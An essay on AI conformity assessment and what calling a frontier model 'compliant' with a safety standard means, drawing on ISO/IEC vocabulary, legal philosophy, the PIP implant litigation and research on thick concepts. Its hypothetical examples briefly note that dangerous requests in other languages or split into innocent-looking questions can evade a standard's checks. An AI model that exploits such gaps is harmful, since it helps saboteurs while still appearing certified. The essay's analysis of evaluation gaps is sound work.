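# What it means for an AI model to meet a safety standard

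## What conformity assessment is, and what it claims about a model

Conformity assessment is the practice of showing that something meets written requirements. Test laboratories, inspectors and certification companies do this for toys, lifts, food factories and medical equipment, and governments often rely on their results when deciding what a firm may sell. Developers and regulators now apply it to artificial intelligence, including frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The phrase "complies with a safety standard" comes from this practice, but people often use it loosely when they talk about such models. They may mean that an official body has approved the model, that the model meets the standard as written, or that the standard itself is good enough.

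The reference vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their *Conformity assessment* (2020), known as ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". ISO/IEC (2025) repeat this in draft guidelines for people who design assessment schemes, and define a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Under this definition, anyone can state a requirement, and it need not be sensible. It can be as detailed as a measured value with a tolerance or as general as "safe to use".

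Four kinds of document now serve as the "safety standard" for frontier models. The first is formal standards, which expert committees draft at ISO, IEC and their European counterparts. The second is codes, above all the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers may use to demonstrate compliance with EU law. The third is statutes that contain requirements, such as the EU's AI Act. The fourth is the safety frameworks that several leading developers publish, their own rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. These documents differ widely in authorship and legal force, but all of them state needs or expectations, so any of them could in principle be the basis for a conformity assessment.

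Suppose M is a frontier model, and S is a standard that limits how often M may help when a user makes a certain class of dangerous request, such as asking for instructions on sabotaging a water supply. M's developer has hired B, an independent certification company, to find out whether M stays under the limit.

### From selection to attestation

B starts with selection, the ISO/IEC term for the planning and sampling that come before any test. B must decide which version of M to examine, whether to examine it with or without the filters that the developer wraps around it, and which few thousand dangerous requests to try out of an endless supply. These choices determine much of what the result can mean. For example, in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took a facial emotion recogniser from an interactive film installation through a full assessment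 cycle, using a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They examined two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and left out others with the same medium level of risk because they lacked time. Their improved system met the criteria for the two dimensions they examined.

The next step is determination, which means gathering evidence through testing, inspection, auditing and similar methods. B sends M its requests and counts how often M helps. At this stage B may report that M stayed under the ceiling on those requests, but in the ISO/IEC draft this result applies only to the items tested, not yet to M as a whole.

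Then someone at B reviews the work. ISO/IEC defines review as considering the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of the selection and determination activities and of their results. "Adequacy" here refers to B's own evidence, meaning whether B tried enough requests of the right sort and scored the answers properly. The reviewer may also check that B applied the requirements the scheme names, but does not consider whether those requirements keep anybody safe.

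B uses the review to decide whether it has demonstrated that M fulfils S. The ISO/IEC draft describes this decision as "the defining activity of conformity assessment". An assessment that ends in a finding of non-fulfilment is still an assessment. If the decision is favourable, B can issue a statement that it has demonstrated fulfilment, a step called attestation. The statement may be a certificate, a mark, a letter or an entry in a public list. It can cover the whole of M even though B tried only a sample of requests, so every certificate of this kind relies on an inference from the sample to the whole model. ISO/IEC add that the assurance does not by itself provide a legal guarantee, and BSI's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the British edition of the vocabulary, warns more bluntly: "Compliance with a British Standard cannot confer immunity from legal obligations."

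Some schemes continue with surveillance, in which the assessor periodically repeats part of the work to keep the statement valid. This matters a lot for software that developers revise every few months. In the simplest product scheme in the ISO/IEC draft, the certifier examines samples of a product type, and its attestation does not cover items the manufacturer makes later. If B certified M on those terms and the developer then retrained M, the certificate would describe a model the developer no longer offers. A scheme can avoid this only if its owner has decided in advance how large a change requires a new assessment.

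### Who assesses, and who assesses the assessors

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A first-party assessor is the provider itself, an investor in the product, or an outside firm that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Contractors who attack M on the developer's instructions are therefore doing first-party work, even if they issue the report under their own name. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a hospital group does when it tests M before buying access. ISO/IEC also include regulators who enforce laws that protect consumers and the public in this category. Only an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no user interest is a third party, which is the position B is supposed to hold.

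ISO/IEC calls a first-party attestation a declaration, and a third-party attestation about a product, process or organisation a certification. Autischer and colleagues call their exercise with the emotion recogniser "self-certification", which is a common term but a contradiction under these definitions. They conclude that their result falls short of compliance with the AI Act, partly because the harmonised standards were still incomplete when they wrote. European bodies are drafting these standards at the European Commission's request to support the Act.

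B's certificate gives little assurance if B is incompetent or biased towards the developer. The usual safeguard is accreditation, a third-party attestation that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accreditation bodies do not certify products, so B's accreditation is not evidence about M. Accreditation bodies may in turn be assessed by their peers, but the chain of assessment has to end with a body whose authority has some other source. In the first edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary (2004), an accreditation body's authority generally came from government. In the 2020 edition, it can also come from contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a scheme, so an accredited assessor is not always accredited under a public authority.

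### Certifying a company and certifying a model

It is easy to mistake what an AI certificate covers. Product certification covers a product, while management-system certification covers how an organisation sets its policies and runs its processes. The AI certificate that companies can already buy, under the December 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001, is for a management system. ISO describes the standard as a set of requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system within an organisation. An auditor who applies it to M's developer would look at how the developer manages risk, data quality and security. The auditor could do this properly without finding out how often M helps a saboteur.

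According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the organisation that receives the certificate may be a single department of a larger one. A newly founded company may also be able to obtain it before its business is fully operational, as long as it has the procedures, policies and governance structures in place and can produce evidence of them. A firm could therefore presumably hold the certificate before it had released any model.

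Other industries have met this confusion before. ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the world association of accreditation bodies, issued a notice warning that certification to ISO 22000, the management-system standard for food safety, does not mean that a company's products are certified or that the company will never have to recall one. Certification should give confidence in the company's ability to supply safe food consistently. A sound management system at M's developer would be worth having too, but it is evidence about the people who made M, not about M itself.

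A management-system certificate can also count towards a product certificate. In July 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the companies that certify AI management systems and the accreditation bodies that assess those companies (ISO, 2025). It sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the time an audit must take. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the text of the standard, allows a product certifier to draw on an existing 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. B could therefore accept the developer's 42001 certificate as part of its evidence about M, but it would still have to examine M for the rest.

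### Four claims about M

A press release can easily treat four separate claims as one, though none guarantees the next: B has attested M, M fulfils S, S is adequate, and M is safe. S is adequate if fulfilling it keeps a model's risk to a level that is acceptable for the purpose S serves.

B can honestly attest that M fulfils S and still be wrong. For example, B might write all its test requests in English, find M comfortably under the ceiling and issue a certificate, while users who write in other languages get dangerous help far more often. S makes no exception for language, so those answers count too. Another certifier might have caught the problem. ISO/IEC caution in their 2025 draft that assessments under the same scheme can differ significantly when the scheme lets assessors choose the specific activities. The assessment method matters as well as the sample of requests. When Autischer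 and colleagues ran technical tests on their emotion recogniser, they found reliability problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed. If B had relied on the developer's paperwork, its certificate would have looked the same but had much less evidence behind it.

Even if B tests in every language and M does fulfil S, S may still be a poor standard. Suppose S counts a request as dangerous only when the danger is visible in a single message. A user could then split the sabotage plan into a dozen innocent-looking questions, and M could answer all of them while staying under the ceiling. The fault would lie with whoever chose the requirements. Under ISO/IEC's draft, a scheme's owner is responsible for developing and maintaining it, and its requirements are supposed to be such that, "when fulfilled, needs and concerns for assurance are resolved". B checks M against those requirements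 as given. The owner can be a government, a trade association or even a certifier, so one organisation may both choose the requirements and check them. Choosing and checking are also harder to separate when a requirement is as general as "safe to use", because B then cannot decide whether M fulfils it without some judgement about safety.

If S is repaired to catch the split-up questions and is now adequate, M may still fail it. But even a model that fulfils an adequate S can be unsafe, because S deals with one class of dangerous request and M does many other things. For example, if M works as an automated assistant with access to a company's computers, it may wipe the accounts by mistake, which S doesn't cover. Even within its own subject, S only holds risk to an acceptable level, and some dangerous answers will get through under any ceiling above zero.

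The reverse inferences are no more reliable. A model too weak to give correct instructions might attempt every dangerous request. If S counts attempts, that model breaches S even though its answers are useless to a saboteur. A model may also meet S for years without anyone assessing it.

ISO/IEC do not specify which of these claims justifies the word "compliant". According to a note in the 2020 vocabulary, the document does not define "conformity" or address the concept of compliance. The 2004 edition briefly explained that conformity assessment deals with the fulfilment of specified requirements, not the wider concept of conformity, and that "compliance" in English refers to the action of doing what is required. The 2020 revision removed this explanation. There are three possible views on when to use "compliant".

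On the recognition view, a model is compliant if and only if the authorised body has recognised it as compliant. On the fulfilment view, a model is compliant if and only if it satisfies the requirements of the standard in force, however good or bad the standard is. On the adequacy view, a model meets a safety standard only if it fulfils the requirements and the standard is adequate. If B is the authorised body and its certificate is the official recognition, then the M that B tested only in English is compliant on the recognition view but not on the other two. The M that follows the letter of S but answers the saboteur's dozen questions is compliant on the fulfilment view, whether or not B has certified it, but does not meet a safety standard on the adequacy view.

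## Compliance as an official status

On the recognition view, B's certificate makes M compliant even though B tested M only in English. The view is more plausible than this example suggests. In much of social life, an official's act gives something its status, and a defender of the view can reasonably ask why compliance should be different.

### What an official act can create

The best-known account of such acts comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) he imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps outsiders away because they can't climb it. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the stones keep outsiders away only because the tribe and its neighbours still accept the line as a border.

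Searle calls facts of this kind institutional facts and gives them the form "X counts as Y in context C". X is the thing itself, Y is the status people give it, and C is the setting in which it has that status. For example, a piece of printed paper counts as a banknote in a given country, and that status gives it powers, such as the power to settle a debt. In our example, X is M, Y is "certified to S", and C is the scheme under which B works. A filter that blocks dangerous answers works like the wall, by physically getting in the way. B's certificate doesn't block anything but, like the line of stones, changes what people are allowed to do. A bank whose purchasing rules require certification may now buy M, which it could not do yesterday.

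The formula can also apply repeatedly, with each status depending on the one before. Accreditation makes B count as a competent assessor, which makes B's signed letter count as a certificate, which makes M count as certified.

Many institutional facts begin with what Searle calls a declaration, an utterance that makes something the case by representing it as the case. For example, a chair adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), a paper on the kinds of things people do with words, Searle identifies some declarations that also make factual claims. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out reports something about where the ball and the runner were. That report can be false, and the umpire could even be lying, whereas adjourning a meeting can't be a lie. But the call also puts the runner out for the purposes of the game, whatever really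 happened. Searle says institutions have such calls because the argument about the facts has to stop somewhere so that the next step can follow.

A certificate is one of these mixed acts. It reports on M and on B's evidence, and when B is the authorised body, it also gives M an official status it didn't have before.

### From status to compliance

The argument for the recognition view can now go in steps:

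1. A model gains certified status through an authorised act, and in no other way.
2. Markets and laws act on that status.
3. "Compliant" means whatever status markets and laws act on.
4. So a model is compliant if and only if it has that status.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which people who find the argument obvious tend to skip. The first step is close to true by definition, and the second is also hard to deny. The bank cannot test M itself, so it looks for the certificate. The certificate is also more than a clue about how the bank will behave. *The Varieties of Normativity* (Zaibert and Smith, 2007) makes this point about a football referee who declares a penalty kick. The declaration is the reason why the players ought to proceed with the kick, not a prediction that they will.

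The best reason to accept the third step is that people can only find out whether a model fulfils a standard by relying on somebody's judgement, since every test is only a sample. If one body's judgement lets a model onto the market and another person's changes nothing, it can seem pointless to insist that the second person might be right. Lawyers have long been drawn to the same thought about courts. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart concedes that once a supreme court has ruled, calling the ruling wrong doesn't change anyone's rights or duties within the system. He cites Bishop Hoadly, who held that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. By that reasoning, B would settle what S requires, not the committee that drafted S.

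### The scorer

Hart answers with an example from games. People often play without an official scorer. They apply the scoring rule themselves, mostly agree, and live with the occasional dispute. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that nobody can challenge a ruling and only the scorer's figures count towards the result.

The scoring rule hasn't changed, though, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. Hart's scorer may record a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, whether through an honest mistake, drunkenness or cheating. The run counts even though the ruling is wrong, which is what Hart means by calling the ruling final but not infallible.

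He contrasts this with an imaginary game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. This scorer could not make an error, because there would be no correct score apart from the scorer's choice. People could play such a game, and might even enjoy it if the scorer were fairly regular, but it would be a different game from cricket.

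Cricketers who state the score themselves apply the same rule as the scorer, though without the scorer's authority, whereas players of scorer's discretion can only predict what the scorer will decide. Suppose a researcher tests M in Portuguese, finds it far over the ceiling and writes that M does not comply with S. On the recognition view, her statement is false while the certificate stands. But she has counted what B was supposed to count. She isn't predicting B's decision, since she may be quite sure that B will leave the certificate in place, and she hasn't misread B's public list.

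Players can score in games that have no scorer, which is another problem for the view. If compliance were recognition, no model would have complied with S before B began operating, however it behaved, and a developer who wanted to follow S before then could not have done so.

Hart accepts that rules don't settle everything, because general words have what he calls open texture, with a core of plain cases and a border where somebody has to choose. S limits how often M "helps", and M might give a vague half-answer that a saboteur could use only with a lot of extra work. If B has to decide whether that counts as helping, and reasonable people could disagree, it may make little sense to say that B got it wrong. The recognition view has some support in such cases, but none where M gives complete instructions and B records a refusal.

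The recognition view could still become true of a particular certification scheme. Hart accepts that a game survives some bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing the same game. Similarly, if B passed every developer who paid, and buyers knew this and kept demanding the certificate, "compliant with S" might come to mean only "on B's list". A buyer would then learn nothing about M from the certificate.

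### Withdrawals, appeals and mistakes

Suppose B learns of the Portuguese results and withdraws the certificate. B would naturally give as its reason that M does not comply with S and never did. On the recognition view, this reason is false when B gives it, because the certificate is still in force, and it becomes true only after B withdraws the certificate. A defender of the view could reply that B can withdraw certificates for any reason it likes, as a club can expel members. But then B could also withdraw the certificate of a model that stays under the ceiling in every language, and the model's developer would have no grounds for complaint.

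Appeals raise the same difficulty. If B rejects a developer's model, the developer may ask a panel to decide whether B was right, and both sides bring evidence about how often the model helps. That evidence would be irrelevant if the right answer were whatever the panel decided. Adding a higher panel doesn't solve the problem because, as Hart notes, appeals must end with a final judgement by people who can also be wrong.

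A defender of the recognition view can say that a certificate is mistaken when the certifier broke the rules of the scheme. This covers many real cases but not M's. If the scheme let B choose the languages, B may have followed every rule and still reached a false conclusion. B could also break the rules and be right about M, for example if a careless employee pasted in another model's results but M was under the ceiling anyway. To describe either case, we need a fact about M that doesn't depend on what B decided.

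### Two statuses

The simplest reply to the four-step argument is that "certified" and "compliant" are different statuses. A model is certified when the authorised body has issued a certificate and not withdrawn it. It is compliant when it satisfies the requirements, and a law or contract may attach consequences to compliance too, whether or not anyone has checked. The first two steps of the argument are about certification. The third applies their result to compliance without showing that the two words mean the same thing.

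Like the scorer, a court that decides whether M complied with S has a rule to apply, even if its ruling is final. This is a reason to doubt that compliance is just another status, conferred by a court instead of B, as a defender might argue.

Much of the view still holds. A bank that bought M last year did buy a certified model, even if later discoveries about Portuguese show that the certificate was mistaken. Some requirements also explicitly include official recognition. If S required a safety board to approve each model before release, the board's approval would be part of fulfilling S. When a vague requirement leaves a borderline case unclear, an authorised decision may settle what counts as fulfilling it from then on. And for a buyer who can't test M, the certificate may be the best available evidence that M fulfils S.

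The duties that come with the status also have limits. Zaibert and Smith object that accounts such as Searle's neglect the radical difference between the "ought" in "you ought to move your bishop diagonally" and the "ought" in "you ought to treat people with respect". A water company's rules may require its purchasing officer to accept M as certified, but it doesn't follow that she ought to connect M to the pumps. Neither status settles whether a bad standard deserves to be called a safety standard.

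### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world, is a hard case for the recognition view. Under the EU's directive on medical devices, PIP needed a notified body, a certifier that an EU state has designated, before it could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them. It hired the German company TÜV Rheinland.

According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), TÜV approved PIP's quality system for designing, making and checking implants in October 1997 and renewed that approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants. It issued a second design certificate in May 2009. The file for the CE mark listed a silicone gel made by Nusil.

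From October 2002, PIP was filling implants with an unauthorised gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes it as a much cheaper industrial silicone and says PIP used it at random, so only some implants contained the proper gel. A woman could find out which kind she had only by having it removed. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. Because the implants might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

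Two PIP implants from the same year could therefore carry the same mark under the same certificates but contain different gel. If compliance were only official recognition, they would have been equally compliant.

A defender of the recognition view could reply that TÜV certified a quality system and a design, so it never recognised the implants with the wrong gel. Searle himself allows that a forged banknote may circulate unsuspected and still not be money, because it doesn't belong to the type that people have accepted as money. This seems the right description of the implants, but it gives up the recognition view. To find out which implants had the status, someone would have to check fulfilment by opening them and comparing the gel with the file. The same would apply to M if its developer, after certification, quietly began serving customers a cheaper version under the same name.

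### What the inspections missed

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance and never examined an implant. The French courts found that PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they heard that an audit was coming.

PIP removed its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its purchasing database but left the figures for Nusil gel unchanged. According to the Cour de cassation, purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Anyone who had compared the Nusil purchases with the number of implants would have seen that PIP must be filling them with something else.

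TÜV Rheinland gives a different account in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). It describes a sophisticated fraud that also deceived the health authorities, and says its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. The company is an interested party, but the French criminal courts did treat it as a victim of the fraud, as Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* confirms. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, who have no such stake, also observe that this kind of certification isn't meant to detect fraud and depends largely on firms' willingness to follow the rules. TÜV says it suspended PIP's certificates as soon as the fraud came to light in late March 2010. By then, some of the implants had been non-compliant for more than seven years.

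### What the EU Court held in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued its certifier, TÜV, for €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the wrong gel if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court what the directive required of a certifier.

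In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But when there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its own obligations, which include establishing whether the certification may stand. The Court also said that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who use the devices, and it left the conditions for their liability to those users to national law.

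The first half offers some support for the recognition view. A certifier can do everything the directive generally requires and still certify a firm whose products break the rules, and the certificate keeps its effects in the meantime. The second half is very hard to reconcile with the view, because it obliges a certifier to respond to evidence that a product it has already certified may not comply. If compliance were the same as recognition, TÜV could have answered any such evidence by pointing to its own certificate.

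### The later rulings

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. It could not find from the material she had submitted that TÜV knew or should have known of PIP's non-compliance before she received her implants.

French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV in 2013, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal. According to a summary published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges should have asked whether TÜV would have seen from PIP's accounts that the company was buying far too little Nusil gel for the number of implants it sold. The case then went to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

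Meanwhile, a second, larger group of women had sued. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence ruled on their case and became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It reasoned that the mismatch between gel and implants called for further investigation, especially unannounced checks, which would have exposed the fraud. Three months later the Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006. TÜV's lawyer said the Paris ruling contradicted both *Schmitt* and a Versailles ruling from that January, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

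The Cour de cassation addressed the conflict in May 2023. TÜV argued that, under *Schmitt*, it had to compare gel purchases with production only if it already had some sign of trouble. The judges replied in effect that the purchasing records its auditors had checked included such a sign. A year without any purchases of the only authorised gel, while production continued, was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. They upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties but quashed the Aix court's award of compensation, because that court had blamed TÜV for the use of the CE mark from April 2001, before the fraud began and well before the November 2004 audit at which TÜV should have noticed it.

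In a companion ruling the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) rejected the Paris court's starting date of September 2006, because the missing purchases of 2004 were already a warning. It also held TÜV's French subcontractor responsible for its auditors' conduct. The auditors had found large and repeated departures from the approved quality system, but played them down and recommended keeping the certification, while growing steadily closer to PIP.

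The Cour de cassation sent the open questions to the appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions the parties could also challenge. The Cour de cassation has since taken the same position in other rulings. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite rulings of January and June 2024 under which the certifier can be liable insofar as it should have made unannounced or evidence-driven inspections that could have revealed the defect. The German and French results differ partly because the courts had different evidence. The French judges could use the criminal investigation, in which TÜV's auditors had explained that checking raw-material supplies was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit.

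## Whether calling a model compliant implies that the standard is good

Supporters of the fulfilment view and of the adequacy view can agree that M stays under the ceiling in S and still answers the saboteur's dozen innocent-looking questions. They disagree about whether a model can meet a safety standard as poor as S.

This dispute is partly about words, but people act on those words. A hospital manager who reads that M "meets the safety standard" will probably conclude that S is a sensible test. If the phrase means that S is sensible, the developer has told her something false, but if the phrase only suggests it, the developer's statement is true and she inferred the rest herself.

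### Grading apples

J.O. Urmson's *On Grading* (1950) uses the official grading of apples to examine value words. Under a scheme that lapsed in 1939, British growers could sell apples as Super, Extra Fancy, Fancy or Domestic, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1959). The United States still has such grades. Under the USDA's *Apple Grades & Standards*, a "U.S. Extra Fancy" apple must be mature but not overripe, clean, fairly well formed, and free from decay, scab and broken skins, among other requirements. An inspector can apply these criteria correctly even if he dislikes apples. But "Extra Fancy" is also a compliment, so growers want it on their boxes.

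Urmson argued that once people accept a set of criteria, whether a particular apple meets them is a matter of fact, while a dispute over the criteria themselves is a different kind of argument. British officials treated the two questions separately. In 1955 a member of parliament asked the agriculture minister to replace the grades "extra fancy" and "fancy" with "fancy" and "choice", as the fruit growers of Kent wanted. The minister answered that a committee of growers, wholesalers and retailers advised on the grades, and that he would refer any proposal from their associations to it (Hansard 1955). Sorters could keep applying the existing grades in the meantime.

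R.M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that value words both convey information about a thing and commend it. If a knife is called good because it is sharp, sharpness is the criterion for calling it good, but "good" does not mean "sharp". According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, Hare thought that a person who commends a sharp knife also endorses the principle that sharp knives are good.

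That comes close to what the adequacy view needs. If calling M compliant commends M for fulfilling S, then perhaps the speaker also endorses the principle that models are safe enough when they fulfil S. But the apple example suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. If growers bred an apple that met every criterion for Extra Fancy but tasted terrible, the inspector would still have to grade it Extra Fancy. A shopper who then complained that these Extra Fancy apples were horrible wouldn't be contradicting herself, because she would be using the grade to report which criteria the apples met. Hare allowed for uses like hers. *Thick Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he thought a speaker could remove the evaluation from a word such as "rude" with scare quotes or a certain tone of voice. The question for "compliant" is whether a speaker has to do anything special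 to remove the praise, or whether praise was never part of the word's meaning.

### Thick concepts

Philosophers have written a lot about this question under the name of thick concepts, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act selfish criticises it and also describes the agent as putting himself ahead of others, which is not true of every bad act. Philosophers call concepts such as *good* and *wrong* thin, because they evaluate with little or no description. *Safe* is plausibly thick, since a safe machine has risks that are both low and acceptable.

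On the semantic view, the evaluation is part of what a thick word means. The best evidence is how strange it sounds to use the word and deny the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of someone who says that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but not in any way bad for being cruel. If "cruel" means, among other things, that the act is bad in a certain way, the speaker has contradicted herself.

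On the pragmatic view, a thick word usually conveys an evaluation without stating it, and a speaker can sometimes withdraw that evaluation. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen defends a version of this view using words whose values many people reject, such as "chaste". Someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint will avoid saying that Isolde is chaste, but she will also avoid saying that Isolde isn't chaste or asking whether she is. If the praise were simply part of the statement that Isolde is chaste, it should be absent from the denial and the question, but it seems to remain in the background of both.

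Speakers can also suspend the evaluation if they do it indirectly. It seems acceptable to say that Isolde can be truthfully and neutrally described as chaste, whether or not chastity is a good thing. The philosopher Matti Eklund imagines someone who enjoyed a carnival but found it not lewd enough, and hopes next year's will be lewder. If condemnation were part of the meaning of "lewd", this speaker would be hoping for something she condemns. Väyrynen concludes that speakers normally take the evaluation for granted, because everybody knows how people tend to use the word.

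Defenders of the semantic view can answer the evidence about "chaste". Brent Kyle points out that if the praise is part of the meaning, a person who rejects the praise must think that nothing is chaste. She will then avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste, because asking would imply that the answer is open when she thinks it is settled. A convinced supporter of the adequacy view might avoid asking whether M meets S for the same reason. On that view, if S isn't a real safety standard, fulfilling it wouldn't count as meeting a safety standard.

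### Trying the tests on M

The tests give fairly clear evidence that "M meets the safety standard" does not imply that the standard is good. The simplest test is to add a denial of the praise and check for a contradiction. "M meets the safety standard, but the standard is useless" makes sense, and engineers and campaigners often say such things. "M is safe, but by that I don't mean that its risks are acceptable" makes much less sense. A listener would want to know what the speaker meant by "safe".

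Saying that M meets the safety standard can convey both praise of M and the assumption that S is worth meeting. If B reports that M does not meet the standard, the praise is gone but the assumption remains. The report sounds like criticism of M only because the listener assumes that failing S is a bad sign. The question "Does M meet the safety standard?" conveys the same assumption, since it sounds like a question about whether M is good enough. A critic of S may therefore want to object to the question before answering it, much as people who reject the values behind "chaste" avoid the word altogether.

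The assumption about S is thus easy to withdraw, yet it remains when the sentence is negated, which is an unusual combination. When someone answers a party invitation with "I have to work", she implies that she isn't coming. She can easily withdraw that, but "I don't have to work" doesn't imply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, conversational implicatures, which listeners work out from the fact that a speaker bothered to say something, normally disappear under negation in this way, though one may survive by coincidence.

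Listeners assume that S is good whether a speaker says that M meets it, denies that M does or asks whether M does, probably because people rarely mention a standard unless they think it matters. If so, the assumption comes entirely from the speaker's choice to mention S, not from the meaning of "meets".

Wording can affect whether calling a model compliant implies that the standard is good. "M complies with S, version 2" implies very little about whether S is good, and a critic of S could say it. "M meets the highest safety standards" praises the standards by calling them "highest". "M is up to standard, but the standard is useless" is harder to make sense of than the same sentence with "meets the standard", because "up to standard" usually just means good enough. So a developer who doesn't name the standard benefits both because the claim sounds more like a judgement that M is safe and because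 the reader has no document to look up.

### What people hear as a contradiction

These verdicts rest on one person's intuitions about English, as philosophers' verdicts about thick words did for decades. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran what they believed was the first experiment on the question. They used the cancellability test, which Willemsen describes in a post for The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. The experimenter adds words to a sentence that explicitly deny something it conveys, then checks whether the result sounds contradictory.

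Willemsen and Reuter recruited 868 native English speakers online and kept 779 after a short training round on what "contradict" means. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of sentence. Some read that Amy's behaviour was rude, "but by that I am not saying something negative" about it. Others read that it was friendly, with the speaker disclaiming anything positive, or read similar sentences about Amy's character. For comparison, the rest read sentences that cancelled either part of a word's definition or a mere implication. Participants then rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

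| What the speaker takes back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the definition | It's a couch, but not that it's furniture | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour | What she did was rude, but not bad | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character | She is rude, but not bad | 7.21 |
| Praise of character | She is friendly, but not good | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour | What she did was friendly, but not good | 5.98 |
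| A usual implication | She ate some cookies, but not that she left any | 3.04 |
| An implication that depends on the setting | The chocolate is good value, but not that we should buy it | 2.70 |

The examples in the table are shortened. When Willemsen and Reuter combined the positive and negative words, the ratings for thick words were slightly lower than those for definitions, by 0.69 for behaviour and 0.61 for character. The gaps between thick words and implications were much larger, between 3.6 and about 4 points. Neither side's prediction was exactly right, but Willemsen and Reuter concluded that the results favour the semantic view.

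The Stanford Encyclopedia disputes that conclusion. The experiment tested only blunt cancellations of the form "but by that I am not saying", not indirect ones, such as saying that Isolde is chaste, whether or not that is a good thing. A pragmatic view on which people can suspend an evaluation only indirectly would predict the same high ratings. Willemsen and Reuter accept part of this, and say that their results don't refute every pragmatic account. They also left out words whose values many people reject, such as those connected with religion and sexual morality. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but Väyrynen's case relies on those words.

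The positive words are the closest to "compliant", and people found their praise easier to cancel than the criticism in the negative words. Every positive word scored below its negative partner. Cruel behaviour scored 8.05, while honest behaviour scored 5.12, about the middle of the scale. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily think of cases where honesty does harm, but hardly any where cruelty does good. They also suggest that listeners are less willing to let a speaker take back an insult than a compliment, because a careless insult hurts somebody and a careless compliment doesn't. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, later argued that positive words have two ordinary uses, one that praises and one in which the speaker can convincingly claim to be neutral.

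None of this measures "compliant", because the participants judged words about a person's conduct or character and were not asked about models or standards. The sentences also cancelled a judgement about Amy, whereas the judgement in dispute here is about S. An experiment could easily test the sentence "M complies with S, but by that I am not saying that S is any good". Its rating would probably be much closer to that of the cookies sentence than to that of the couch sentence, because people are familiar with complying with pointless rules. "M is safe, but by that I am not saying that its risks are acceptable" would probably score near the couch sentence. If both guesses were wrong, that would be a serious problem for the fulfilment view.

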